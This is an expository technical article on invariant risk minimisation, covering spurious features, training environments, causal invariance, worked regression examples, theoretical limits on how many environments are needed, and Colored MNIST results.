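# Invariant risk minimisation and its adversarial forms: training one predictor to hold across environments

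## Background: spurious features and data from several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that the model relies on patterns that hold in all of them and ignores patterns that vary. In the usual example, someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can classify nearly all of its training pictures correctly by the colour of the ground. It then labels a cow on a beach as a camel, even though the picture is an easy one.

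Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) offered this as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which proposed IRM. Nobody trained that network, although Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, describe it as something that happened. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, did observe a similar failure when they gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. It labelled a third picture "mammal" but not "cow".

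"Recognition in Terra Incognita" measured how much worse a classifier does in new places, using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The classifier was trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested both there and at nine other locations in the same region. Its error was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, so even with most of the background gone, the error rate was more than twice as high at the new locations. The mix of species was similar in the two groups, so it probably does not explain the difference.

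Larger and newer models still have this weakness. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared how well five families of current vision models recognise an object beside things it usually appears with (a toaster with a microwave) and beside things it doesn't (a toaster with a car). The gaps ranged from 5.4 to 11 percentage points. They were smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce them. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto progressively less fitting backgrounds. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models tested, by about 9 to 19 points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst. When shown backgrounds with no object, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among a thousand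 classes.

The same experiments also show why discarding all context would be a poor remedy. When Bersch and colleagues put the objects on blank or noisy backgrounds, accuracy dropped by 12 to 16 points. Context carries useful information, but it is difficult to find out which parts of it will still be present in new data.

### Environments, risk and the trouble with shuffling

An *environment* is one source or condition of data collection, such as a country, a camera location or a period of time. Each environment e supplies pairs (X^e, Y^e) of an input and a label, drawn from its own joint distribution. A *feature* is anything one can compute from the input, such as the greenness of a picture. A feature is *invariant* if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, and *spurious* if that relation changes between environments.

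Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable, so one could be used to predict the other. For IRM, a correlation that holds in every environment is not spurious, whatever its cause.

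To score a predictor f, one picks a loss ℓ, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. The *risk* of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R^e(f) = E[ ℓ( f(X^e), Y^e ) ]

Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the data from all the environments and looks for the f with the lowest average loss on the pool. It is the baseline that every method in this field has to beat. ERM will use greenness if that lowers the average loss.

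We can split the predictor f into a *representation* Φ, which turns the input into features, and a *classifier* w, which turns the features into an answer. Then f = w∘Φ, with Φ applied first. (The literature calls w a classifier even when the task is regression.) In the cow example, Φ might return one number for the colour of the ground and another for the shape of the animal, and w would weigh them. The split is useful because no choice of w can use a feature that Φ leaves out.

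Differences between environments can provide evidence that greenness is spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, so there is no reason to expect it to have either value in a third. Pooling and shuffling the two sets hides this difference. If each country supplied equally many cows, 85% of the cows in the pool stand on grass, and nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the link is always 85% or varies between countries.

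Shuffling is nevertheless standard practice, because most learning methods assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and shuffling makes that true. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". A well-known example is MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original data, from the American standards institute NIST, came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, and so lost the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

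The environments in the training data are only a few of those that a predictor may meet. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples: data from ten countries, when the predictor will also have to serve all the others, and economic data up to today, when the predictor will have to work in the future. Write E_tr for the training environments and E_all for the much larger set of all environments that might occur. The *out-of-distribution risk* is the largest risk anywhere in that larger set:

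R^OOD(f) = max over e in E_all of R^e(f)

This is a severe standard, because a predictor that does well in ninety-nine environments and disastrously in the hundredth has a disastrous out-of-distribution risk. Nobody can compute this risk, since E_all contains environments that no one has observed and some that are purely hypothetical (Arjovsky and colleagues mention switching off the Sun). Any method for minimising it has to rely on E_tr, so we need an argument from the theory of causation for why what held there should hold elsewhere.

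### Structural equations and interventions

A *structural equation model* is a list of equations, one for each variable, that state how nature produces that variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use a very small one:

X ← noise₁

Y ← X + noise₂

The equations use an arrow instead of an equals sign because X helps to produce Y, while changing Y directly would not affect X. Suppose X is rainfall and Y is the level of a river, both measured as departures from their averages, and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1.

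An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. It may hold a variable at a fixed value, or shift or rescale its noise. Each intervention yields a new joint distribution, and so a new environment. Suppose a second region has the same kind of river but more variable rainfall, so that its first equation is X ← 3 × noise₁. Predicting the river from the rain by least squares gives a slope of 1 in both regions, because the second equation has not changed. The slope for predicting the rain from the river is Var(X) / (Var(X) + 1), which is 0.5 in the first region and 0.9 in the second. This slope depends on both equations, so changing either one changes it.

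The same reasoning works for larger models. As long as interventions do not change the label's own equation, the relation between the label and its direct causes stays the same whatever they do to the other variables. The relation between the label and its effects usually changes. In the cow pictures, moving to another country changes where the cows stand but not why a person looking at the animal calls it a cow.

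Predicting from direct causes works across environments only under certain conditions, which are easy to break. The prediction has to use all of the direct causes, because, as Peters and colleagues point out, the relation can shift if some are missing. A hidden variable that influences both the causes and the label can also make the relation shift. Interventions on the label's own mechanism are normally ruled out, since no prediction is safe if that mechanism can change arbitrarily. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this slightly by letting the amount of noise in the label vary within a finite range, because more noise makes the predictions worse without changing which prediction is best.

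The link to out-of-distribution risk takes one line of algebra. Suppose that one predicts the river level as b × X, for some number b, and measures the loss by the squared error. The risk is then

E[(Y − bX)²] = (1 − b)² E[X²] + 1

If b is not 1, sufficiently extreme rainfall makes the first term arbitrarily large, so the worst-case risk is infinite. At b = 1 that term vanishes and the risk is 1 in every environment. The causal coefficient therefore minimises the worst-case risk. Bühlmann states this as a general property of linear models when the environments may disturb the inputs but not the label's mechanism. The result depends on extreme rainfall being possible. If rainfall never varies much, a value of b slightly off 1 increases the risk very little.

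### From selecting variables to learning a representation

Bühlmann traces the reasoning from causes to invariance back to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Peters and colleagues were the first to reason in the other direction, from observed invariance to causes, with a method called *invariant causal prediction*. For every subset of the measured variables, the method tests whether the best prediction of the label from that subset has the same coefficients and the same leftover error in each environment. It discards the subsets that fail and reports the variables common to all the remaining subsets.

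One example comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied significantly more in cells where other genes had been disabled than in unaltered cells, so the empty subset of predictors failed the test. Once the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, and the second gene became a candidate cause of the first.

If the method's assumptions hold and its tests run at the 5% level, then with a probability of at least 95% every variable it reports is a direct cause. Such guarantees are rare in this area. The method achieves this by being cautious. Given a single environment, or several identical ones, the empty subset passes and the method reports no variables.

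Invariant causal prediction suits tables of measurements, such as gene activities, but not photographs. It tests subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Twenty variables give more than a million subsets, and even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables. Peters and colleagues describe shortcuts, such as screening out unpromising variables first or capping the number of causes, but these don't solve the more basic problem that pixels are the wrong variables. A cow can appear anywhere in the frame, so no fixed set of pixels represents it. As Arjovsky and colleagues observe, the causal relationships are between the things in front of the camera, not between the pixels.

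They proposed learning the representation Φ by optimisation instead of selecting variables. The goal was to find features on which the same classifier is the best choice in every training environment. This made the idea usable with neural networks, but it gave up the statistical test and much of the certainty the test provided. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (ICML 2026) describes the experimental record of invariant methods since then as mixed.

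Part of the reason is that the optimisation is hard, and several attempts to make it easier borrow from game theory. In a *game*, several players each choose an action, and each player's payoff depends on all their choices. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In a *minimax* problem, one player tries to minimise a quantity that an opponent tries to maximise, as when a modeller picks f and an imagined adversary then picks the environment where f does worst. Ahuja and colleagues made the training environments the players, and other versions train the representation against an opponent that is given the environment each example came from.

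Training such a predictor first requires an exact definition of "best in every environment", and then environments that differ enough for this requirement to constrain the predictor. These can be found or constructed. The next step is to choose a training objective. The original version adds a penalty to ERM, and much of the work is getting it to converge. The game-based and adversarial methods replace the penalty but have their own convergence problems. The last step is to select one of the trained models and evaluate it, usually without any data from the environments where it will be used.

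## The aim: one predictor that is optimal in every environment

The aim of IRM is to find a representation Φ and a classifier w such that w is the best classifier to put on top of Φ in every training environment at once. Such a pair is an *invariant predictor*. Several may exist, and IRM looks for the one with the lowest total risk. Arjovsky and colleagues wrote this as a constrained problem:

minimise Σ R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over all e in E_tr

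subject to: for every e in E_tr, no classifier w̄ has R^e(w̄∘Φ) < R^e(w∘Φ)

The first line on its own is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The constraint holds if, for every country, no classifier using the features in Φ does better than w on that country's data. Accuracy can still differ between countries, since one country's photographs may be blurrier.

Checking a single candidate representation Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment, so every constraint contains its own optimisation problem. This makes the problem hard to solve directly, so practical versions replace the constraints with a penalty on a gradient.

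### Equal expected labels

For the two most common losses, the constraint has a simple statistical meaning. Take the squared loss first, and consider all the examples in environment e for which Φ returns some value h. If the classifier predicts c for them, their expected loss is

E[(Y^e − c)² | h] = Var(Y^e | h) + (E[Y^e | h] − c)²

Only the second term depends on c, so the best prediction is the average label. One classifier can be optimal in two environments e and e′ only if the averages agree:

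E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h] = E[Y^e′ | Φ(X^e′) = h]

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, leads to the same equation. If a fraction p of the examples with value h are cows and the classifier assigns probability q to "cow", the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. With cows coded as 1 and camels as 0, p is again the expected label. Suppose a grassy picture shows a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% of the time in another. No single probability minimises the loss in both, so a representation that returns only greenness violates the constraint.

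The equation applies only to values of h that occur in both environments. If each country's pictures had a different watermark and Φ preserved it, no value of h would occur in both. An unrestricted classifier could then use a separate rule for each country, and the constraint would not rule anything out.

### A worked example with two features

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a label Y that has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂:

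X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. In the first training environment σ² is 10, and in the second it is 20. To continue the river example, X₁ could be rainfall, Y the level of the river, and X₂ the reading of a slightly inaccurate gauge. Least squares gives these results:

| Features used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
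|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

With both features, the coefficients are in general 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. The gauge is equally accurate in both regions, but rainfall predicts the river less accurately where σ² is larger, so the regression gives the gauge more weight there. With X₂ alone, the coefficient is σ²/(σ² + ½), which also changes with σ². Only the regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient that does not depend on σ². Its errors on the training data are more than ten times as large as those of the other two regressions.

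A little algebra confirms that no other mixture would do. If a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is invariant, multiplying it by a constant cannot improve it in either environment. This requires

σ²(a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) = b²

The left side doubles when σ² goes from 10 to 20, while the right side does not change, so both must be zero. Then b = 0, and a is either 1 or 0.

The solution a = 0 always predicts zero. It is the basis of a common objection to IRM, which is that a predictor that ignores its input can be perfectly invariant but useless. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that the risk term rules out such a predictor. Here, always predicting zero has risks of 20 and 40, a total of 60, while predicting X₁ has a total risk of 30. A constant representation is also not always invariant. If cows are more common in one country than in the other, the expected label differs between them even when Φ discards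 the whole input.

The reply works only if the model can express a better invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where a linear model can't. The label is X², and environments differ in the variance of X. X is the only cause of the label, but the only invariant linear predictor is the one that always predicts zero.

### What could change in a new environment

Arjovsky and colleagues allow future environments to change the equations for X₁ and X₂ in any way, and to vary the noise in Y within a finite range. Suppose the gauge breaks and always reads a million. The two-feature rule from the second environment would then predict a river level of about 950,000, with a squared error of around 900 billion. The rainfall-only rule's error would not change.

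But if only σ² could change, dropping the gauge would usually be a mistake. Fitting both features to the pooled data gives coefficients of about 0.06 for rainfall and 0.94 for the gauge. In a new region with σ² = 100, this rule would have an error of about 1.3, against 100 for rainfall alone. Rainfall alone has a lower error only when σ² is below about 0.9, and then only slightly. So the case for the invariant predictor depends on the possibility that something will interfere with X₂, which happens in neither training environment. The shifting coefficients suggest that the relation between X₂ and Y depends on several mechanisms, any of which might change.

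Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), uses a version in which the training data do show that kind of change. In this version, X₂ ← βY + noise, all noise has variance 1, and β is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A rule that uses both X₁ and X₂ and is fitted at β = 10 has an error of about 0.01 in that environment. Its error would be about 865 at β = −200, which Arjovsky gives as a possible test environment. A rule that uses only X₁ has an error of 1 in all of these environments.

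### Pooling the data and training for the worst case

The river example is a useful test for methods that do without the constraint. The simplest such method, pooling, fails because the gauge is so informative in both training environments. Every average in the regression is a linear function of σ², so pooling equal amounts of data from each region gives the same result as a single region with σ² = 15. More data from the same two regions would only make the estimates of the same coefficients more precise.

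Since the goal is a low worst-case risk, one might instead minimise the worst risk among the training environments:

minimise over f: max over e in E_tr of (R^e(f) − r_e)

The baselines r_e are optional constants that stop a noisy environment from dominating the result. In the river example without baselines, the second region always has the higher risk, so the method returns that region's coefficients, 0.05 and 0.95. If we use the variance of Y in each region as its baseline, the first region becomes harder and the method returns 0.09 and 0.91.

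Arjovsky and colleagues show that this holds more generally. The problem is equivalent to minimising a number M subject to R^e(f) − r_e ≤ M in each environment. Under standard differentiability and regularity conditions, the gradients of the risks, each multiplied by some non-negative weight, sum to zero at the solution, so the solution is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks. For linear regression it is the minimum of that average, so worst-case training amounts to ERM with different weights. For a neural network the equivalence is looser, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. In the river example, every choice of weights gives the gauge a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95. Arjovsky describes this as interpolating between the training environments, whereas discarding a feature whose coefficient varies makes it possible to extrapolate beyond them.

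Invariant causal prediction would reject the correct answer here, because it tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in both regions, and the error from predicting Y with X₁ has a variance of 10 in one region and 20 in the other.

### Matching the distribution of features

A third approach comes from *domain adaptation*, which aims to transfer a predictor from a source environment with labels to a target environment without them. It looks for features that have the same distribution in both. In domain-adversarial training, the best-known version, a second network is trained to predict from Φ(X) which environment an example came from. Φ is trained to support good label predictions while making the environment as hard as possible to predict. If the second network does no better than chance, the features have similar distributions in the two environments.

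IRM requires the *label given the features* to behave alike across environments, while feature matching requires this of *the features themselves*. In the river example, the variance of aX₁ + bX₂ is σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b², which is the same in both regions only if a and b are both zero. Matching therefore discards every linear feature, including the cause. A nonlinear Φ could keep the sign of X₁, which is positive half the time in both regions. But when X₁ is positive, the average river level is about 2.5 in the first region and 3.6 in the second, so this feature matches without being invariant in IRM's sense.

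Matching can also do harm when only the proportions of the labels change. Suppose half the examples are positive in the source environment and 90% are in the target. Identical feature distributions force the classifier to predict "positive" equally often in both. If it does so for half the examples, it can be right about at most 60% of the target, even if the source data alone would have been enough to train a perfect classifier. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, but that does not follow from their numbers.)

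One variant matches the features separately within each label, which handles changes in label proportions. Arjovsky and colleagues show that it can still fail when the mix of inputs changes. In their example, the relation between input and label is the same in every environment, so the whole input is already an invariant representation. But for almost any change in how often the inputs occur, matching within labels rules out every informative representation.

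Researchers often justify feature matching with an upper bound on the error in the target. The bound is the sum of the error in the source, the distance between the two feature distributions, and a term λ*, which is the lowest combined error that any one classifier using Φ could achieve in the two environments. Because λ* depends on Φ, removing a useful feature can bring the distance to zero while making λ* large. Many researchers nevertheless treat λ* as a constant and try to reduce the other two terms.

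### When invariance gives the lowest out-of-distribution risk

The original IRM paper did not prove that solving the IRM problem minimises the out-of-distribution risk. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved it for one broad family of environments. They divide the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assume that the distribution of the label given X₁ never changes, while everything else may vary freely. They also define invariance more strictly than Arjovsky and colleagues, requiring the whole distribution of the label given Φ to be the same across environments, rather than only its mean.

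For squared loss, every solution of the IRM problem then has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk if four conditions hold:

- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- The probability density of the label given X₁ is continuous.

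For cross-entropy, the last condition changes: at least two labels must be possible at every value of X₁.

The proof has two main steps. The first shows that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than predicting the mean label given X₁. For any environment, the family contains another with the same X₁ and Y in which X₂ is unrelated noise and so cannot help. The second step shows that a representation Φ cannot be invariant across the whole family if it uses X₂. Suppose X₁ is the shape of an animal, X₂ is the background, and some blurry shape could be either a cow or a camel. In one environment in the family, every cow with that shape stands on grass and every camel with that shape stands on sand. In another, the backgrounds are swapped. If Φ depends on the background, the same value of Φ indicates a cow with certainty in one environment and a camel with certainty in the other. This argument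 needs some uncertainty about the label, which is why the cross-entropy version requires two possible labels.

The first condition is the main difficulty, since it amounts to assuming that the training environments already differ enough. Toyota and Fukumizu point out that this condition does not hold in general, and that the known ways to guarantee it cover only simple linear models. Their theorem also assumes an exact solution of the IRM problem, so it does not apply to practical approximations.

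The theorem does not cover the river example, because the noise in Y varies between environments, so the distribution of Y given X₁ does too. The conclusion still holds by the same reasoning. Using X₁ as the prediction of Y never gives a risk above the largest permitted noise variance, and no predictor can have a lower risk than that in an environment with that much noise and a gauge that gives random readings.

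Approximate invariance is still useful. Arjovsky proved that the error in any test environment is at most δ_ERR + C × δ_INV. Here C is the largest possible loss, δ_ERR is an upper bound on the training error at every value of the representation, and δ_INV is the largest difference between any two environments in the label's distribution given the representation. Small departures from invariance therefore raise this bound only slightly. But δ_INV covers all environments, including unseen ones, so nobody can measure it without further assumptions.

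### When ordinary training is enough

If the best prediction from *all* the inputs is already the same in every environment, the constraint adds nothing. This is *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the expected label for a given input does not. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how many examples are enough for each method in this setting:

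ERM: (8L²/ν²) × log(2|H|/δ)

IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) × log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) × log(2/δ)

|H| is the number of candidate predictors, L and L′ are limits on the loss and its gradient, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The tolerances are ν for excess risk and ε for departures from invariance. When |H| is large, the first IRM expression is the larger one, and it exceeds the ERM requirement only by (8L²/ν²) × log 2, however many candidates there are. Both methods approach the same predictor. These are sufficient numbers of examples, so the comparison shows that the guarantees are similar, and actual performance could still differ.

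But when the label influences one of the inputs, as with the gauge, or a hidden variable influences both, ERM converges just as reliably to a predictor that uses the spurious feature, and no amount of data corrects this. For IRM, (16L′⁴/ε²) × log(2|H|/δ) examples are enough to come within a distance proportional to √ε of the invariant predictor. This guarantee covers linear and polynomial models and requires many sufficiently different environments.

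Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST, which is MNIST with the digits coloured red or green. In each version, colour helps to predict the label in the two training environments, either alone or together with the digit, but is misleading in the test environment. For the version with covariate shift, they labelled the pictures by digit alone and favoured those whose random colour agreed with the label. ERM and IRM performed about equally well on this version. In the other three, colour depended on the label, on the noise in the label, or on a mixture of the two, and IRM had the lower test error. This did not always make IRM useful in practice, because when colour depended on the noise its error was 0.45, compared with 0.7 for ERM and 0.5 for random guessing.

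Photographs labelled by people may be close to covariate shift, because annotators see the same picture as the model and tend to agree on what it shows. Ahuja and colleagues suggest this as one reason ERM has kept up with newer methods on standard image benchmarks. Arjovsky makes the related point that in the cow pictures the animal's shape, not the background, completely determines the label, so ERM would learn to use the shape if it had unlimited data covering every combination. On this view, the cow on the beach is a problem of limited data and very flexible models. The covariate-shift guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the inputs in each environment cover the whole input space, which no real collection of photographs does.

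ERM is also hard to beat if future environments are drawn from the same distribution as the training environments and only average performance matters. Arjovsky advises using it in that case, unless one knows more about how the environments are related.

### Invariance as a standard of truth

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) defends the aim on more philosophical grounds. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, objects to the standard way of training language models, which makes the training text as probable as possible. If the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appeared often enough in that text, the model would repeat it. A person would notice that encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers all contradict it. Lopez-Paz argues that we should instead judge a statement by whether it holds across many situations. He follows the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined objective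 facts as those that stay the same under all admissible transformations.

He uses the regression on X₁ and X₂ to show that a true account of how data arise can fit the data worse than a spurious one. The example supports this, since the causal rule has much larger training errors. But it does not show that whatever is invariant is true. Always predicting zero is also invariant in this example, and a mistake that every source repeats is invariant too.

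Lopez-Paz concedes that there has been limited evidence that IRM improves on ERM. He blames the difficulty of the optimisation and the fact that a single label contains little information about how a classifier arrived at it. He expects language models to provide more information because they can write out their reasoning. In the procedure he proposes, a model lists perspectives that might affect the answer to a question, answers from each of them, and then extracts what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Lopez-Paz presents this as a sketch and reports no experiments with it.

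The main counterargument he considers is that enough data would cover every correlation in every environment, so a model trained on it would not need a separate principle of invariance. He answers that the world keeps producing new environments. Gairola and colleagues found that larger vision models depend less on context but still depend on it, which fits his answer but is far from proof that IRM would do better.

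The defence also depends on someone being able to tell which changes of situation should not change the answer. Lopez-Paz accepts that nobody can know this in advance, and he expects people to work it out gradually, as scientists do when they revise a theory and the conditions for testing it together. He also acknowledges a problem with letting a language model propose the perspectives, which is that they all come from the same training data. Asking from several perspectives can show that an answer depends on how the question is framed, but if the wrong capital appears throughout the training data, the model will probably give it from every perspective.

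## Obtaining training environments that differ enough

Training environments are useful for IRM if the spurious features relate to the label differently in each, while the invariant features relate to it in the same way. A random split of one dataset fails the first requirement, because the parts differ only by sampling noise.

Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can fail the second requirement. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that this may produce real differences but destroy the invariance being sought. In the river example, one could split the records from a single region with σ² = 10 into those with above-average gauge readings and those with below-average readings. On days with exactly average rainfall, the river level would then average about 2.4 in the first group and −2.4 in the second. Rainfall would no longer have the same relation to the river level in both groups, so IRM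 would reject it even though it is the cause.

Separating days of extreme rainfall from days of moderate rainfall would be safer, because the river responds to a given amount of rain in the same way in both groups. But this split wouldn't lead IRM to reject the gauge. The best rule that uses both features gives rainfall a weight of 1/11 and the gauge 10/11, however much the rainfall varies. That rule is therefore invariant across the two groups, and IRM would select it over a rule that uses rainfall alone because its error is lower.

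Time has no natural divisions, so splitting data into separate periods discards the information that neighbouring periods are related. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) argues that this can lead to worse predictors, and gives the example of predicting how busy the processors in a data centre will be.

### How many environments a linear model needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models, known as Theorem 9. It assumes that the data arise as follows:

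Y = γ · Z₁ + ε

X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

Z₁ holds the invariant features, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of them. Z₂ holds everything else and may be correlated with both Z₁ and ε. The learner sees only X, a list of d numbers in which the matrix S mixes the two sets of features. Some linear operation must recover Z₁ from X.

The representation Φ is a matrix of rank r, which means that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. The environments must satisfy a diversity condition called *linear general position*, which has two parts. Their number must be greater than

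d − r + d/r

and, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

E[X^e X^eᵀ] x − E[X^e ε^e]

taken over all the training environments, must span more than d − r dimensions. If so, any predictor that uses a representation of rank r and is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.

The vector in the second part is half the gradient of the squared-error risk for a predictor whose coefficients differ from the correct invariant ones by x. A classifier on top of Φ can be optimal in every environment only if Φ maps all of these gradients to zero. A matrix Φ of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional subspace to zero. If the gradients span more dimensions than that for every nonzero x, only the predictor with x = 0 can be invariant.

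With ten inputs and a representation of rank 5, the formula gives 10 − 5 + 10/5 = 7, so the theorem requires at least eight environments. It requires twenty for rank 1 and three for rank 9, so a representation that discards less needs fewer environments. Once there are enough environments, the diversity condition is mild, because the sets of environments that violate it have measure zero.

This number of environments is sufficient but not always necessary. For the river example, with two inputs and a representation of rank 1, the formula gives four environments, although two were enough to single out rainfall. For images the number is unrealistic, reaching 853 for 784 pixels and a representation of rank 10. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for non-linear representations.

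### When spurious features outnumber environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked what IRM learns when there are too few environments. They pointed out that Theorem 9 starts from a representation of a given rank, while nothing in the IRM objective ensures that rank. They studied classification with the following model:

y = 1 with probability η, and −1 otherwise

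z_c = y μ_c + Gaussian noise with variance σ_c²

z_e = y μ_e + Gaussian noise with variance σ_e²

x = f(z_c, z_e)

The features in z_c are invariant because η, μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while those in z_e are spurious because μ_e and σ_e depend on the environment. The function f mixes the two without losing information, so a suitable representation could separate them. The analysis assumes unlimited data from every environment, so none of the failures it describes come from small samples.

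Let E be the number of training environments and d_e the number of spurious features. For linear f and Φ, the result is a sharp threshold:

- If E > d_e, every predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from trivial predictors and exceptional sets of environments.
- If E ≤ d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint. It also has a lower risk than the best predictor that uses only invariant features, so the exact solution of the IRM problem uses spurious features.

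A combination of spurious features can pass as invariant. Suppose cow pictures have two spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with variance 1. For cows, these average 2 and 1 in one country and 1 and 2 in another. For camels, the averages have the opposite sign. Neither feature is invariant alone, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both countries and has variance 2. The best coefficient for such a feature is twice its average for cows divided by its variance, so the sum's coefficient is 3 in both countries.

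Suppose the animal's shape is an invariant feature that averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, also with variance 1. If the two animals are equally common, shape alone classifies 84% of the pictures correctly, and the sum alone classifies 98%. IRM would use both and reach 99%. In a new country where the two spurious features averaged −2 and −1 for cows, the same predictor would be right about 7% of the time.

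A third training country could reveal the problem. If the averages for cows there were 2 and −1, no weighted sum of greenness and brightness would have the same best coefficient in all three countries. Finding a misleading combination generally means solving one equation per environment, with one unknown per spurious feature. A solution usually exists unless there are more environments than spurious features.

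Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant predictor, as the sum does here. This happens when the misleading combination separates the classes more cleanly than the invariant features do and the classes are not too unbalanced.

They checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as badly as ERM when the spurious correlations were reversed, although with exactly six it occasionally found the invariant solution. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. Even then, training often ended at the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

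Rosenfeld and colleagues' result requires fewer environments than Theorem 9. If ten inputs consisted of five invariant and five spurious features, it would require six environments instead of eight. But they expect complex data to have many more spurious features than there are environments available.

### Non-linear representations

For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues found a different problem, which more environments do not necessarily solve. They constructed a representation that treats familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Around the average spurious features of each class in each training environment, they drew a ball large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. The representation returns only the invariant features inside these balls and all features outside them, where the classifier on top makes the same predictions as ERM.

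On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the invariant one. In the simplest case, where all the spurious features have variance 1, the two differ on at most a fraction p of the examples:

p = exp(−d_e × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

Here ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, p is about four in a million. The penalty for violating invariance is roughly proportional to p², so it is negligible too.

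In a new environment whose averages lie far enough from all the training averages, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like one trained by ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error can exceed 97%. IRM was meant for such environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in this setting it does not fundamentally improve on ERM, because it is reliable only where the training environments already cover the possibilities.

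The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. A neural network might never learn such a contrived rule. Still, a low training loss and a low penalty cannot guarantee invariance in unfamiliar environments.

### Why two environments have sometimes been enough

Despite these results, IRM has worked with very few environments in some experiments, the best known being the original Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. A predictor that uses shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time, so colour is the better guide during training. ERM reached 17.1% accuracy in the test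 environment and IRM reached 66.9%. A model that saw the digits in grey, and so could not use colour, reached 73.0%.

Another experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" extended the river example to ten causes and ten effects. It used three training environments, although Theorem 9 would require thirteen for a representation of rank 10. IRM recovered the true coefficients more accurately than ERM, usually by orders of magnitude.

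Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that in such problems a representation can give matching predictions in two environments only if it captures the causal features. In the successful cases, the environments differ in a simple way. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature with two values, so two environments already outnumber the spurious features. In the experiment with ten causes, the environments differed in a single noise level.

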